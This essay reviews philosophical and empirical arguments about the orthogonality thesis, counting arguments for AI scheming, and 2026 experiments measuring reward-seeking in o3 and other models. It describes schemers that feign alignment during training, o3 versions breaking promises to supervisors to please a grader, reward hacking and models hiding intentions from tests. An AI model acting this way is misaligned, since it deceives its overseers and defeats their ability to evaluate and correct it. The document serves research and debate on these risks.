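This is a problem for strong orthogonality, which tacitly assumes that a goal is a separate part that can stay the same while everything around it changes. How serious the problem is depends on how hard it is to translate a goal into new concepts, which nobody has measured. Sometimes it is easy, since physicists know that a paperclip is mostly empty space and can still want and buy paperclips. Taylor says that her case is not mathematically rigorous and that a good method of translation would change her mind about this argument.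 She also rejects the opposite view, that all intelligent agents end up with the same goals.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence but deny that it supports the usual argument for AI risk. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say "intelligence" means general ability like ours, only greater, in the first premise, and skill at reaching a given goal in the second. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

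Müller and Cannon object to the obvious repair, which is to use the general sense of intelligence throughout. They point out that a general intelligence can step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear AI expect it to realise "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction Müller and Cannon think is arbitrary.

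Häggström replies that a thought can be accessible as something to consider or as something to believe. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them. But intelligence also helps us avoid false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, so whether the superintelligence would conclude that keeping promises is better depends on whether that is true. For a machine that cares only about Go, "better" means "more wins", and by that standard keeping promises has no value in itself.

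This reply assumes that "better" can only mean better by the machine's own standard. Häggström has another reply that doesn't assume this. The machine could know exactly what people mean by "wrong", agree that killing them is wrong in that sense, and still do it because it cares about winning at Go. Müller and Cannon briefly consider an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation, and then suggest that it might have no motivation at all. But lacking moral motivation doesn't imply lacking all motivation, since the machine still wants to win.

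They implicitly assume that an agent able to reflect on its goals will find that it also cares about some standard other than its present goals. People often do, but they have many goals and can use one to criticise another. For example, the adult who lets the child win already cared about the child.

### Moral truth as a corrective

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Some expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths as it would discover mathematical ones, and then to act on them. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and notes that András Kornai has used this argument as a starting point for studying the morality of AI.

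Häggström separates three claims that must all be true for moral realism to defeat orthogonality. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he does not think anyone can rule it out. Suppose someone gives the first claim a credence of 0.6, the second 0.6 if the first is true, and the third 0.5 if both are. Their credence in the combination is then 0.18. Anyone who gives orthogonality a credence of 0.99 can give the combination no more than about 0.01.

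The third claim is the most doubtful, and realists can reject it without giving up realism. Armstrong quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. AIXI and similar constructions illustrate the same point more precisely, because a moral truth can affect what AIXI does only if it helps to predict reward. A realist who expects all intelligent agents to become good has to say either that AIXI would not really be intelligent or that no smaller machine could share its indifference. Arbital replies to the first that a definition changes nothing in practice, since a machine that can build a shell of solar collectors around a star is just as dangerous whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

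The argument from stable goals is less useful here. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason had never been a true paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this answer was partly circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible, which the realist denies.

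There are also possibilities between orthogonality and the Tall Order. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, imagines an agent's goal moving through the space of goals as the agent reflects. Orthogonality suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order that it would always settle in the same place. It might instead settle in one of a limited number of places, depending on where it started, which would refute orthogonality without involving any moral truth.

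Realism might not protect humanity either. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this morality would turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and that is unlikely to be human brains.

### Values as a filter

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that intelligence and values can be separated. They evolved together in animals. A bitter taste is both a judgement that a berry is bad and a prediction that it may be poisonous, and eyes mostly detect dangers and opportunities. In this view, values are filters that select what is relevant to an organism.

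He argues that without such filters, a mind would face the frame problem, the impossibility of checking everything that might matter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider 30^60 (about 4 × 10^88) sequences, and the real world has far more possibilities. A paperclip maximiser that tried to list every obstacle would have to include termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, as well as the ways of dealing with each and how those ways affect one another. Heylighen concludes that no machine could judge everything by a single goal and still cope with the world. He thinks large language models avoid the problem because they learned human values along with human knowledge, and that orthogonality therefore does not apply to them.

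Heylighen is probably right that no agent can work by exhaustive search, but this is equally true of an agent that wants to save lives. Chess programs beat every human without examining 4 × 10^88 sequences, because they too can ignore most moves. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts usually work only in one field. Arbital's story of the aliens who pay for paperclips suggests otherwise. People who accepted the offer would use their ordinary sense of relevance to make paperclips, and would know, for example, that rust matters more than sunspots.

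Heylighen assumes, without saying so, that a sense of what is relevant must bring moral values with it. But knowing that people dislike pain is useful to both a doctor and a torturer. Heylighen observes that a language model's answers to different prompts may seem to express different, even inconsistent, values, which suggests that one set of filters can serve many ends. His evidence from evolution concerns how existing minds came about, while weak orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. That evidence bears more directly on which goals a machine is likely to pick up if it learns from human writing.

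## From possible goals to likely goals

Even if a brilliant machine with a harmful goal is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone will build one. The quickest armchair argument for the likelihood claim, that someone will, is the *counting argument*. According to this argument, far more possible goals are bad for humanity than good, so a trained system will probably end up with a bad one.

### Counting schemers

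The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a well-known argument from possible goals to likely ones in a 2023 report on *schemers*, AI systems that pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because whether it wants paperclips or the decimals of pi, it has the same reason to behave well until training is over. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer can therefore earn high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

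Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and prefers a *hazy* one, which does not compare numbers. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still score well, he argues, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". Anyone who accepts the strict argument should expect a schemer, but a person could accept the hazy one and give scheming a credence of only 0.2 or 0.3.

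Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, responded with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A neural network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on data it has not seen. A network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on unseen data. More networks therefore memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that memorise.

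One example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 pairs. The number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. A function picked at random from them would get about one in 20,000 of the other sums right, yet the real network learned to add pairs it had never seen. Larger networks can represent even more functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs, yet they usually generalise better than small ones.

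Training can also reach the bad networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly and fail on new data. In one experiment, these networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close by them but ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

So gradient descent, which trains these networks through small corrections, does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data. Counting settings of the weights would make more sense than counting functions, since many settings can produce the same function. But nobody knows what share of a large network's settings would make it a schemer. The parallel with memorisation defeats the strict argument as it stands, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely.

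### Bertrand's chord

Both counting arguments rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that you should give every outcome the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. This works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Elsewhere, the probabilities can depend on how you divide up the outcomes. Belrose and Pope point out that if you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", you will give every event a 50% chance.

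The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Each side is ½ from the centre, so a chord is longer if its midpoint is less than ½ from the centre.

| How to pick the chord | When it is longer than a side | Chance |
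|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | If the first point is a corner of the triangle, the second must fall on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random distance from the centre, between 0 and 1, and draw a chord there | The distance must be less than ½ | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint | The point must fall in the inner circle of radius ½, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

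Each method makes the values of a different quantity equally likely, and "at random" doesn't specify which quantity to use. The question therefore has no answer until someone says how the chord is drawn.

The same goes for a "random" goal. Shannon avoided the problem in his proof about codes by choosing the random process himself, a series of coin tosses that an engineer could carry out, but nobody chooses an AI's goal that way.

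A defender of counting can reply that the exact method hardly matters, because almost any list of possible goals drawn up without human beings in mind will contain very few that are good for us. This is a fair answer to someone who would start from 50-50. But developers do have human beings in mind, and they train language models on human writing and human feedback. Goals that are rare among the possible ones may therefore be common among trained models. Similarly, almost no possible DNA sequence codes for an animal with legs, yet such animals are common because evolution is not a random draw from the possible sequences.

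Claims that agents with "most goals" would seek power also depend on which goals are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, and assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to rank highly. On this assumption, an agent is as likely to rank human extinction first as human flourishing. This is a reasonable way to model ignorance, but it poorly describes training meant to favour one of the two. Even so, the paper finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give unless we know something about its goals. Predictions of power-seeking work better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

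### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith welcomed the critique but thinks its conclusion is too strong. Suppose that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly led us to expect a film, but that is hardly a reason to stop expecting Chinese food. Likewise, Carlsmith thinks that it would once have been reasonable to worry about memorisation, and that we learn little about schemers from that worry turning out to be wrong.

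The restaurant example makes counting look more reliable than it is for goals, though. Restaurants need customers, so a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants is probably one where people eat a lot of Chinese food. Nothing similar links the number of possible goals to how often training produces them.

Carlsmith has a better example, a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. If we knew nothing more, most of us would give any particular inhabitant about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. That answer seems sensible even though nobody designed the town to be fair like a die, and anyone who completely rejects the principle of indifference has to explain why. Part of the explanation may be that a town divides naturally into people, whereas nobody has found a natural way to divide up goals.

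He also asks what we can infer about schemers from the success of neural networks. If gradient descent tends to produce networks with a certain property, critics have to name the property and show that schemers lack it. They can't just say that good networks do the same thing on new data as on old, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. A bias towards simplicity might even favour schemers, since their goals can be very simple.

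Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is too ambiguous to support that conclusion. They also suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it detects a subtle cue that it can escape. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on simplicity either, because scheming takes extra thought. He says that if there is good evidence about what training favours, he is happy to focus less on counting.

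The two sides also disagree about what a goal is. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" that explained its behaviour, one might count goals without counting behaviours. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, and they think an explicit objective may not explain much anyway. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick something useless to patients, like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than scheming, for example by blackmailing administrators.

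Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. A person who wants to go to New York buys a flight there because of that goal, and a sufficiently strategic AI might work the same way. This dispute also bears on strong orthogonality, since a machine with a separate goal slot could presumably swap one goal for another easily.

### What training selects

Researchers have recently begun to measure which tendencies training strengthens. Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics to predict the effect. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the attempts and its average advantage in score is Ā, then each batch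 of training strengthens it by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 gets the same push as one that appears in 10% with an advantage of 0.1. A behaviour that never appears gets no push at all, however well it would have scored. The number of *possible* behaviours is not in the formula, so it makes no difference how many of them are bad.

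Training can also strengthen a trait that nobody rewards. If a model's correct answers happened to be its politest ones, rewarding correctness would make it more polite. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to separate the effect of selection on a trait from changes in how the trait is passed on. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school maths problems and tracked a few features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers helped predict whether training would strengthen or weaken it, but not by how much. This gives the likelihood claim a plausible mechanism, although internal features are very different from goals.

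These formulas work poorly in the case Carlsmith describes. A model whose goal is to do honest work and a model whose goal is to please its grader will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards honest work. They will get equal scores, so training on that reward won't favor either model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They chose training over stating these preferences in the prompt because a model might treat the statements as false or as a sign of a test.

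In one test, each copy had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks more than earlier versions did. Training made much less difference when the documents described a conflict between two other parties. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

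OpenAI did not intend o3 to break promises to please a grader, so these results support the likelihood claim. They also provide a small real example of weak orthogonality, since o3 is good at programming and has an aim its makers would not have chosen. But weak orthogonality covers every feasible goal at much higher levels of intelligence, so a single example adds little support for it. The results also don't show that o3 was a schemer, because the test does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

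*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it makes generalising from one company's training run risky.

One of the o3 researchers, Meinke (2026), does generalise, writing in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, meaning that they reason about what will score well and act on it. He distinguishes this from older cases of reward hacking, such as a program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points without any concept of reward. A competent reward-seeker behaves well while it thinks a good grader is watching, but Meinke expects it to misbehave once it predicts that the grader is absent or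 easy to fool.

If Meinke is right, developers have a serious problem, but a different one from what we would expect under the counting argument. Under that argument, goals should be scattered over a huge space, whereas convergence on reward means that training leads to one goal in particular.

In theory, this might happen because training reinforces a habit more often when it helps with more kinds of task. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced in ten rounds, while "work out what the grader wants" helps everywhere and can be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with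 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring such pressures. Developers could test the toy model's prediction by making the tasks more varied and checking whether reward-seeking becomes more common.

Training can produce varied results when there is no fixed standard of reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model choose its own scores during training. Zhong repeated the run 60 times from the same starting model, and each run ended somewhat differently. One model became a Party loyalist, another loved the universe, and a third produced hyphenated word salad. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a persona is not the same as a goal. Still, many of the personas are recognisable from human writing, which one would not expect of minds drawn at random from the space of all possible minds.

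Narrow training can also have broad effects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment* when the effects are bad. Højmark and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which training a model to cheat for reward made it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Developers can partly prevent this by wording training prompts so that the cheating no longer goes against instructions. These findings support the likelihood claim but also suggest that the outcome depends on fairly small details of training.

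Good traits can spread too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. If OpenAI's result holds more widely, it will count against the likelihood claim for models trained this way.

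All these experiments are about which tendencies training produces, so they provide almost no evidence about strong orthogonality. To test it, someone would have to train equally capable systems to pursue different goals and compare how much computation each goal requires or how much it reduces performance.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Some researchers think this kind of experiment should largely replace armchair argument. Defenders of orthogonality rely on David Hume's distinction between *is* and *ought*, but Hume also held that we learn what causes what only from experience. Anthropic's statement of its views on AI safety describes the space of possible AI systems, failures and remedies as "large and difficult to traverse from the armchair alone". Anthropic still sees a use for theory, and it allows that some frightening problems might appear only in very advanced systems.

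In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticize a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They object that the book offers parables instead of evidence, and that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They give the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives would fit, including a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes the plot seriously without specific evidence.

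But we dismiss the poisoning plot because we have long experience with colleagues and their cookies. The lack of specific evidence is less reassuring for superintelligent machines, because we have no such experience with them.

Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Evolution can act only on genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like a person's upbringing, and that "you do get what you train for". They add that the misbehaviour listed in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as blackmail and flattery, is typically human and not alien.

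However, the likelihood claim requires only unintended goals, not alien ones. The o3 experiment also shows how a model can learn what it was trained to do without learning what its developers wanted. The training rewarded whatever the grader approved of, and the model learned to pursue the grader's approval.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against waiting because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so any method for preventing this has to work "on the first try". Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, as most technologies do. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that developers could find and fix problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

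This works for problems that show themselves early. A commenter under the essay objects that some may not appear until systems are very capable. A schemer, by definition, hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is a schemer. If a test would catch a clumsy schemer 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 5%. If it would catch a skilful one only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to about 19%.

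Tests can also improve, and conceptual work has helped improve them. Carlsmith wrote about reward-seeking models in 2023, three years before Højmark and colleagues measured the tendency in o3. The experimenters needed the idea to know what to test for, but only the experiments could show that the tendency was strong in late versions of o3 and absent from Olmo 3.
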